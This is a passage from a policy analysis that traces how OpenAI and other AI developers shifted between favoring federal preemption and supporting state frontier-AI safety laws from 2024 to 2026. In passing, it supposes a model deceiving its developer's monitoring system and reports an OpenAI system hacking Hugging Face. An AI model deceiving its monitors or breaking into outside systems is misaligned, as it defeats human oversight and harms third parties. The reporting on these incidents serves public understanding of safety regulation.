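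In another change to OpenAI's position, Lehane asked Congress to preempt state laws, which Kwon had not done. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, wrote that OpenAI no longer wanted federal legislation. This is almost right, but a footnote in the filing acknowledges that preemption would require an act of Congress, so OpenAI did want a federal law. That law would bind the states and let companies choose whether to take part.

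A company that stayed out would remain subject to state law, so the government would be offering something valuable in return for access to models. But as Meyer pointed out, most of the top developers had already agreed to similar testing under President Biden, so the public would have given up state laws largely for things the companies had already promised.

In its filing, OpenAI lists among its values that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. The filing names no agency to enforce those standards and no penalty for violating them.

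Lehane also argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That concern is fair, but it applies equally to federal laws, so it supports regulating American developers lightly at every level of government rather than preferring Congress to California.

### What the others requested

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google asked for preemption more directly than OpenAI did. It urged the administration to support federal legislation displacing state laws that affect frontier models, and called this "properly a federal prerogative". The national framework it proposed would include voluntary technical evaluations for major risks. Google accepted that some uses of AI might need sector-by-sector regulation, but said developers should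 not be responsible when customers misuse their models. It also opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's safeguards.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, was the most open about wanting few rules for developers. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that the federal government must lead in regulating a national market for AI models and should "regulate harms, not AI model development". They wanted governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and to fill gaps where necessary. States could police harmful conduct within their borders. Under this plan, no government would impose safety duties on the training of a frontier model.

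Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. The government would first need the staff, computing equipment and classified facilities to judge that evidence. The proposal was weaker than Amodei's 2023 request for tests that a model must pass before release. Anthropic also reported that its newest model already showed worrying improvement at tasks related to biological weapons, so it already had some of the evidence that its proposed requirement depended on.

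Meta and Microsoft said less about state laws. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, which lists the companies' main requests, includes Meta's warning that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, but nothing from Microsoft on state laws. Platformer described most of Meta's filing as a defense of openly released models.

| Filing, March 2025 | Preemption of state laws? | How broad? | Binding federal duties on frontier developers? | Which comes first? |
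|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for companies that join a voluntary partnership | Frontier safety laws, though it complains of all 781 bills | No | Preemption, with technical standards to develop later |
| Google | Yes | State laws affecting frontier models | No; voluntary evaluations | Preemption doesn't wait for any duty |
| Meta | Complained of differing state rules | Not specified | Not among its main requests | Not specified |
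| Microsoft | Not among its main requests | Not applicable | Not among its main requests | Not applicable |
| Anthropic | No | Not applicable | Yes, testing, if evidence shows critical risks | Government capacity, then duties |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Wanted federal leadership in place of the states | Model development; states keep policing harmful conduct | No | Not specified |

None of the six asked for the licenses that Altman and Microsoft had proposed in 2023. The political climate explains only part of this. A company gains little by asking officials for something they have just denounced, but it could evidently still ask this White House for some binding rules. IBM, which had told senators in 2023 that it saw no need for a new agency, now wanted any AI legislation to include requirements on transparency and documentation, according to IAPP.

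The law that OpenAI and Google wanted didn't have to include federal standards. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who supported OpenAI's request, observed in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that Congress could write its own standards for frontier models or simply stop the states from doing so. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, tried to connect the two by asking for a moratorium on state frontier-model laws "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). That condition would have given the moratorium a stated end point, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the standards were strict or that Congress would ever adopt them.

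### Altman's second Senate hearing

On May 8, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. He said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. Cruz asked if he would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach sounded great. When Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system like Europe's, in which the government had to approve AI in advance, Altman said it would be disastrous.

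Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was also a system of prior approval. His defenders can point out that Cruz had described an unattractive version of prior approval, and that Altman had always meant licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for ordinary products.

The second point is weaker because OpenAI no longer thought such systems were far away. In its March filing, it said America's AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence", and gave this as a reason to free developers from state laws. In 2023 Altman had treated the same prospect as the reason to license them. He could have changed his mind about whether licensing works, or about how much it would hurt the country in competition with China. Either would be a respectable reason, but it would mean he had changed what he wanted from the federal government, and a preference for federal rules over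 state ones doesn't explain that change.

### The ten-year moratorium

Within days of the hearing, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI, including existing ones, but not laws that made AI easier to use. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

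The ban would have affected far more than frontier safety laws. Alvarez writes that its definitions of an AI model and an automated decision system could have covered almost any computational tool. Her examples of rules at risk include Minnesota's and Texas's restrictions on political deepfakes before elections, and a Texas court's requirement that lawyers certify they haven't used AI to fabricate evidence. Cruz's Senate version lacked the House version's exemption for criminal laws, so it might also have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

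The moratorium offered no federal standard to replace these laws, no agency to oversee developers and no deadline for Congress to provide either. Supporters compared it with the 1998 ban on new internet access taxes. Alvarez answers that the tax ban covered a single, well-defined activity. It deprived states of some revenue, but a ban on regulating AI may leave them unable to protect people from a new harm.

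Senate procedure made the ban harder to pass. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority but only if its provisions mainly concern the budget. Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money. His office presented this as a condition on $500 million of new funds, but Alvarez thinks the wording probably applied the condition to the whole $42.5 billion program. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version with some exceptions.

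Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise. She wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy first, and said that until then "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Alvarez, who was glad to see the moratorium fail, attributes its defeat to bad drafting and the reconciliation rules, and doesn't think nearly every senator objects to limiting state AI laws. After the compromise collapsed, its remaining supporters also had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail.

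There is less public evidence of developers' support for the moratorium than the argument about it suggests. Amodei opposed it under his own name. Altman, answering Cruz, was friendly to the general idea but did not endorse a ten-year ban. For several of the largest companies, the main evidence is reporting about their lobbyists. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban, and Alvarez also writes that big technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for it. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the ban that month, though.

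This kind of lobbying leaves few statements to quote, and a lobbyist may push for a provision in the hope of narrowing it later. The written requests were narrower than the House moratorium. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws on frontier models, but the House moratorium would also have stopped the laws on hiring and deepfakes that Kwon had encouraged states to write. TechNet's moratorium would have ended once there were national standards, while the House version would have lasted ten years with or without them. Not every company that filed in March can fairly be said to have requested the May bill. But whatever a company had written in March, if it lobbied for the bill, it was supporting a ban on state rules with no federal rules attached.

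### Amodei's alternative

Amodei objected to the moratorium in a New York Times essay on June 5. He called it too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and said that unless it came with a federal plan, states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them, publish those policies, and explain before release what they had done to make each model safe. Anthropic proposed a more detailed version in July. It would apply only to the largest developers, require a published safety framework and a summary of test results for each model, and make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. Later that month, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* again called transparency standards for AI development a crucial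 next step.

Amodei wrote that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws and give the country a single framework. He and OpenAI both ultimately wanted one set of national rules. OpenAI wanted Congress to offer preemption in return for voluntary cooperation, while Amodei wanted Congress to impose a federal transparency requirement before displacing state ones. He is the best example of a developer who preferred federal rules without opposing state rules in the meantime.

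His proposal was still modest. Anthropic already published a safety framework and test results, so the law would have required little new from it while making less open competitors publish similar information. The proposal was also much weaker than his 2023 one. Anthropic had moved toward lighter rules too, though it still wanted some to be mandatory.

### The August letter to Newsom

The moratorium's defeat left California free to pass SB 53, which was then before the legislature. On August 12, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing a way to keep the state's requirements from duplicating federal work. The company's summary, OpenAI (2025), recommends that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it meets either of two conditions, both of which OpenAI already met. The developer could have a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or it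 could have signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice.

Suppose a developer signs an agreement with CAISI in January and finds in March that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring system. Under SB 53 as California later enacted it, a large developer must already have published a safety framework, and must report the deception to the state within 15 days or face a penalty. Under OpenAI's proposal, the state would have counted the developer as compliant from January. CAISI would have learned of the deception only if the agreement required a report or the developer chose to make one. CAISI also had no power to fine the company or delay a release.

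The proposal had advantages. CAISI's staff can test a model themselves, while California mostly receives documents that the developer has written. And if a developer left its agreement, its state duties would presumably return, so California's law would have given companies a reason to keep cooperating with a federal center that can't compel them to. But CAISI's testing doesn't do everything a state law does, such as giving the public a safety framework to read.

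The European option was more demanding. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries large fines. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to writing a safety framework, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents to EU officials. But either route would have been enough, so a developer could have avoided those commitments by choosing the CAISI agreement.

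OpenAI's willingness to let compliance with a European code satisfy California's requirements is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's argument that the US government should handle frontier safety because of national security. It fits the patchwork argument much better, because a company that has already prepared one set of safety documents would want every government to accept them.

The federal compliance option in SB 53 as enacted is much narrower. It covers only incident reporting, and a voluntary testing agreement would not obviously count as an equivalent federal standard.

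OpenAI wrote that it "has consistently argued that consistent federal guidelines are the best way" to encourage innovation and stay ahead of China. It is fair to say that OpenAI had consistently favored federal over state rules since Kwon's letter. But "guidelines" fits what OpenAI asked for in 2025, not the mandatory licensing Altman asked for in 2023.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. Four weeks later, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, mostly about electricity for data centers. He again asked the federal government to preempt state frontier safety laws for companies that worked with CAISI, and he was clearer about when binding federal rules should come. Standards for frontier models were still at an early stage, he wrote, and "federal regulations should not outpace consensus-based standards". He wanted any future regulation to set objectives instead of detailed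 methods, protect companies that followed recognized standards, and expire unless the government renewed it.

This is a reasonable way to design a regulation when the science is immature, but Lehane applied the caution only to companies' federal duties. Those would begin only after experts had settled the standards, while protection from state laws would begin as soon as Congress agreed and the companies joined CAISI's program. Neither step had a date. He also called states useful "laboratories for democracy" and listed child safety, AI education and workforce training as suitable subjects for them. He did not mention bias in hiring or deepfakes, which were on Kwon's 2024 list.

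### The defense bill and the executive order

The White House had meanwhile looked for ways to discourage state laws without going through Congress. Its July *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome AI regulations". In the same passage, the White House promised not to interfere with prudent laws that didn't unduly restrict innovation. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that the administration had not carried out the threat by November.

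PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills* noted in August that technology companies also kept pressing the White House and Congress to block state laws. On November 17 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans were considering adding a ban on such laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the plan the next day. He used the industry's word "patchwork", writing that the country must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

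Scalise had released no text, so nobody could check whether his proposal contained a federal standard. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a poison pill, Quinlan reported. Some Republicans also objected. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state had the right to pass its own AI protections, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final defense bill in early December.

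On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. An order can't preempt state laws by itself, as TechTarget had explained in the spring, so this one used indirect pressure. It created the Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told White House officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on certain subjects such as child safety.

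The administration argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries. It also objected that some states were regulating business beyond their borders, and claimed that laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. That last claim has little to do with frontier safety laws, which don't prescribe a model's answers.

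Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, responded at a Washington conference in February 2026. He called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He suggested SB 53 as a national standard.

Trump's order did call for a federal law, as the administration could point out, but it required only a proposal and began the pressure on the states without waiting for Congress to pass it. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

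## Why did OpenAI turn to state laws in 2026?

By the end of 2025, Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, and California and New York had both enacted safety laws for frontier models. In 2024 Kwon had asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. In 2026 OpenAI changed tactics and began encouraging more states to legislate, and by September it wanted them to continue until Congress acted.

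### How reverse federalism developed

Lehane calls this strategy reverse federalism. When he first described it, he named three routes to a single national standard. Congress could pass a law, several large states could pass matching laws, or the president could issue an executive order exempting companies from state laws if they joined voluntary federal testing.

The executive order would have closely resembled the trade OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but without the act of Congress that the company said at the time was required for preemption. The order Trump signed in December 2025 contained no such exemption.

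OpenAI put its effort into getting states to pass matching laws. In a February 2026 opinion piece for Fox News, *AI raises the stakes for national security*, Lehane (2026) called the California and New York laws "landmark AI safety legislation". In May he gave an interview about the plan, which Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described as a backup now that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Lehane wanted several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. Illinois was next, and he expected other Democratic-led states to use the three states' laws as templates.

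Lehane said he had modeled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they didn't let people sue over violations. His example shows that states can adopt similar rules without Congress, but also that those rules may be the ones companies prefer.

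He also told Politico that the states would in effect be creating "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". That isn't quite right, because Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for licenses and compulsory tests, which none of the three state laws contains. In 2025 OpenAI had asked for a voluntary federal partnership, which is weaker than any of the three laws.

In its policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) said that once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, it supports preempting state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. This is close to one-to-one preemption. In 2025, OpenAI had wanted the opposite order, with protection from state laws starting before any binding federal rules.

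On July 15, Lehane said states should share three elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that without discipline the states would drift into "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. But his list went beyond two of the three laws he praised, because neither California nor New York requires an audit.

Under reverse federalism, nothing legally requires the states to stay aligned. Any legislature can add a duty that the others lack, as Illinois did, so OpenAI has to persuade each state separately. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the company had hired three people for state policy. One had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House and would cover the Southeast.

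### OpenAI's support for the three laws

Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This is clearly true of SB 315, the Illinois bill, which OpenAI endorsed in mid-May while it was still before the legislature. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

The claim about SB 53 could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI backed the bill before it became law. Lehane's August 2025 letter to Newsom, sent while the bill was pending, did not mention SB 53 by name, according to a September news report, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. In a post about the letter, OpenAI asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace industry tangled in state-by-state regulations. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed the bill.

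Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents were mostly taking their complaints to Wiener's office in private, so the public record probably doesn't show all the lobbying. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that supported SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both that bill and SB 1047. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Still, his account fits the August letter, whose proposal would have let OpenAI meet its state duties through agreements it already had.

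The state frameworks that OpenAI's June 2026 agenda supports include SB 53, which Newsom had signed eight months earlier, and the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed the previous December. Calvin said OpenAI had succeeded in watering down the RAISE Act too, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. OpenAI therefore endorsed a version closer to what it wanted than the one New York's legislature had first passed, though its support may still have been sincere.

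Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping the two laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected any suggestion that a single stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

### The liability bill in Illinois

Before supporting SB 315, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill in 2026, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on February 4, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) also lists the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among these harms.

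This protection would have applied only to a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website, according to the text quoted in JBizNews' *OpenAI Backs Illinois Bill Limiting AI Liability To ‘Critical Harms’*.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its model then helps someone shut down hospital computers, seriously injuring 150 patients. Normally the patients could sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because they would usually have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer that had published its two documents would have owed the patients nothing. The protection applied only to very large harms, so if the same mistake had injured 50 patients and done little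 damage to property, they could still have sued under ordinary law.

There is a case for some limit on liability, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a developer even if a criminal had misused its model. The shield would also have given companies a reason to publish their safety plans, but laws like SB 53 already require this of large developers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability.

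Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting catastrophic risks, and made developers liable if a model caused a child serious harm.

In its testimony for SB 3444, OpenAI again warned of a patchwork of state laws, and the bill would have lapsed once Congress legislated. About a month after the press reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the company endorsed SB 315, a bill requiring audits. OpenAI had accepted more state oversight, but it had also tried to use state law to reduce its potential liability after a disaster.

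### The request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was developing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Wiener told Pho that narrowing the law after the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had gone against the usual assumption that businesses prefer fewer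 rules.

Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislature's session was due to end on August 31, which left little time to amend the law that year. But OpenAI was asking for a new legal duty on itself, which it had not done in its 2025 letters.

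### The September post and the four California bills

On September 9, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough for AI-accelerated AI development. He wanted common testing, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity, with duties only for the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop.

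Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Until it did, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He still encouraged them to converge on common safeguards, but added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

He then endorsed four bills that California's legislature had already passed, and all four became law that month.

| Bill | Main effect | Who has new duties | Outcome |
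|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for independent organizations that assess AI systems | Organizations that want the state's designation | Newsom signed it on September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from audits for compliance with state law | Auditors | Newsom signed it on September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for chatbots used by minors | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | Newsom signed it on September 10 |
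| AB 1864 | Requires makers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that produce it, to follow a federal screening framework | Those manufacturers | Became law on September 30 |

Only SB 1119 puts substantial new duties on OpenAI itself. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. AB 1864 applies to biotechnology companies, which face penalties of up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). Lehane's endorsement of SB 813 and AB 1405 can have had little effect on Newsom, who signed both the same day.

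The endorsements are more significant as a change in OpenAI's argument. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI had made the same argument for two years. Lehane still preferred federal rules for independent assessments, but thought California could help establish them in the meantime. AB 1864 also concerns biological weapons, a risk Kwon had wanted federal agencies to manage. California will now enforce a screening framework written by a federal committee.

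Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and wrote that it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which bills.

In January 2026, KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a children's bill similar to SB 1119 in the previous session. By then the company had agreed with that bill's co-sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, to drop their competing ballot measures and back a joint one. On Friday, August 28, legislators amended SB 1119 to narrow the situations in which families could sue AI companies, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill the same day. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) made the endorsement public on Monday, shortly before the bill passed.

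Gizmodo said it was unclear what part, if any, Altman had played in the amendments. Under the final law, companies can still face liability if they fail to act when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### How far OpenAI moved from its 2024 letter

| Question | Kwon, August 2024 | Lehane, July 2026 | Lehane, September 2026 |
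|---|---|---|---|
| May states regulate frontier safety? | No | Yes, but they should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to Washington | Yes, though he prefers federal rules for independent assessments |
| May they do so before Congress acts? | No | Yes, by passing laws that mirror one another | Yes, and they should keep going |
| May they go beyond one another? | He wanted no state frontier laws | Somewhat: he praised the Illinois audits but warned of "policy creep" | Yes, while converging on common safeguards |

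OpenAI reversed its answers to the first two questions. Lehane's answer to the third changed noticeably in the eight weeks between his posts, and his September position is close to the one Wiener took against OpenAI in 2024. The company's long-term aim has changed less. It still wants a national law that eventually replaces state frontier laws.

### Why the position changed

OpenAI says it turned to state laws because AI became more powerful. Lehane told The Next Web that the technology had reached "a different chapter", and in his September post he cited the capabilities of Astra, the company's newest model. This explanation fits the dates of the August request and the September endorsements, but it is less convincing for the original turn to the states. Lehane was praising the California and New York laws by February, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, before both Astra and the Hugging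 Face incident. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so concern about hacking could have influenced the May endorsement.

Deadlock in Congress fits the earlier dates better. Curi describes reverse federalism as a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. But Congress had not passed a frontier safety law in 2024 either, when OpenAI opposed California's bill. By 2026, Congress had also failed to stop the states, so a company that opposed state rules could no longer count on the federal government to block them.

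Lehane came close to confirming this in his Politico interview. He said that regulation was always going to happen in states such as California, and the only question was "what kind." He also said that a government role gives the public confidence in AI, which matters to a company facing growing public opposition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concluded that, without federal rules, AI companies were now dictating their own. The August 2025 letter and SB 3444 support the view that OpenAI wanted to shape laws it couldn't prevent.

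The Illinois audits are harder to explain this way. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits, and told Politico he was pleasantly surprised when it didn't. He thought the company's earlier state lobbying had been "extremely reactive and haphazard", while Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset after OpenAI realized some of its approach wasn't working. His praise is somewhat more credible because he had fought the company over SB 53. But the reset could also be good strategy, since a company known for opposing every state bill would have less influence over the next one.

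## Have developers backed binding federal bills?

In 2026, OpenAI endorsed state laws and also told Congress what a federal law should contain. Its June 2 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposed quite a few safety duties for developers, whereas the three federal bills it had endorsed in 2024 imposed no such duties.

### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

The blueprint would require developers to test frontier models for severe risks, such as loss of human control or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would have to add safeguards and explain why they considered the remaining risk acceptable. They would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. Much of this comes from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also proposed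 security requirements for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Companies that broke these rules would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI did not suggest an amount for a fine. It also wrote that liability law should not give developers blanket safe harbors. That position differs considerably from SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill it had supported that spring.

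The largest addition to the state laws is a compulsory federal evaluation. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

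Suppose Congress set the deadline at 60 days, and five developers submitted models in the same month to CAISI, which had staff for only three evaluations. Two models could go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them. If CAISI found that one of the three it tested could help a novice make a dangerous virus, the developer could still release that model after disclosing the finding. The developer might then be violating its separate duty to have appropriate safeguards, but OpenAI did not explain who would decide that.

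There are good reasons for both limits. A deadline keeps an understaffed agency from delaying a model indefinitely, and CAISI has had plenty of trouble with staff and money. An evaluator that can't block releases is also less likely to become a licensing office. But Altman asked the Senate for a licensing office in 2023. He wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, while the blueprint would only require developers to have their models tested. That requirement still goes much further than what OpenAI asked for in 2025, when it wanted federal testing to be voluntary.

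Anthropic went further eight days later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Amodei had recommended a similar system to the Senate in 2023.

### When would preemption begin?

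OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". The phrase could mean when the president signs the law or when the federal system is working, which might be years later.

This worried the Institute for Security and Technology more than anything else in the blueprint. Many of the proposed duties depend on things that don't exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, while preemption needs only a sentence in a statute. If Congress enacted everything together, state law could disappear before the federal replacement was ready. The institute pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. The institute also questioned whether Congress needed to create a private assessment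 industry for about five companies, when government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risk from AI, was friendlier in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He thought OpenAI's blueprint well exceeded expectations and could be the start of an acceptable deal. But he argued that million-dollar fines would not force a large developer to comply, that the administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress might weaken requirements that were already compromises in the states.

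He was also wary of preempting every state law on frontier risk. He thought it would be fine to displace state rules on audits or safety frameworks if federal law covered the same things. But if Congress displaced all state laws on the subject and then never acted again, the public would have given up a lot in return for some transparency.

Newsom's November proposals include a cap on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's blueprint also covers that risk but would only have CAISI measure it. Under OpenAI's wording, federal law would apparently displace California's cap because both address the same risk, even though no federal cap would replace it. One-to-one preemption would probably leave the cap in place if Congress had regulated only audits and reporting. OpenAI's version looks like one-to-one preemption but is broader, because it matches federal and state laws by the risk they address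 rather than by what they require.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, two days after OpenAI's blueprint, three House Republicans and three House Democrats released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. Both compromised, since Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and Trahan had wanted stronger oversight of AI.

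The draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

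CAISI would become a regulator outside NIST with $100 million a year, ten times the budget the Associated Press had reported. It would license the private auditors who check whether developers' safety measures are adequate. Bullock sees a gap in the draft because it would penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but not clearly for ignoring the auditor's advice.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The sponsors argued that a clear federal framework would protect the public without holding back American companies. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

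Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that had urged Congress to act after the SB 1047 veto, opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the bill would turn existing state protections from a minimum into a federal maximum, just as the technology was changing fast. He said states had been a backstop for twenty years while Congress stalled. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

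Carson's objection is strongest for dangers that nobody has legislated on yet. It is weaker for the existing frontier laws, because the draft would replace their main provisions with similar federal ones and add powers that no state has.

### Why Bullock would not pass the draft as written

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. Some commentators believed the clause would displace only the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws and others like them, but he doubted a court would read it so narrowly.

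Part of the problem is the draft's definition of "development", which includes choosing what to train a model for, fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Many state rules could affect one of those activities.

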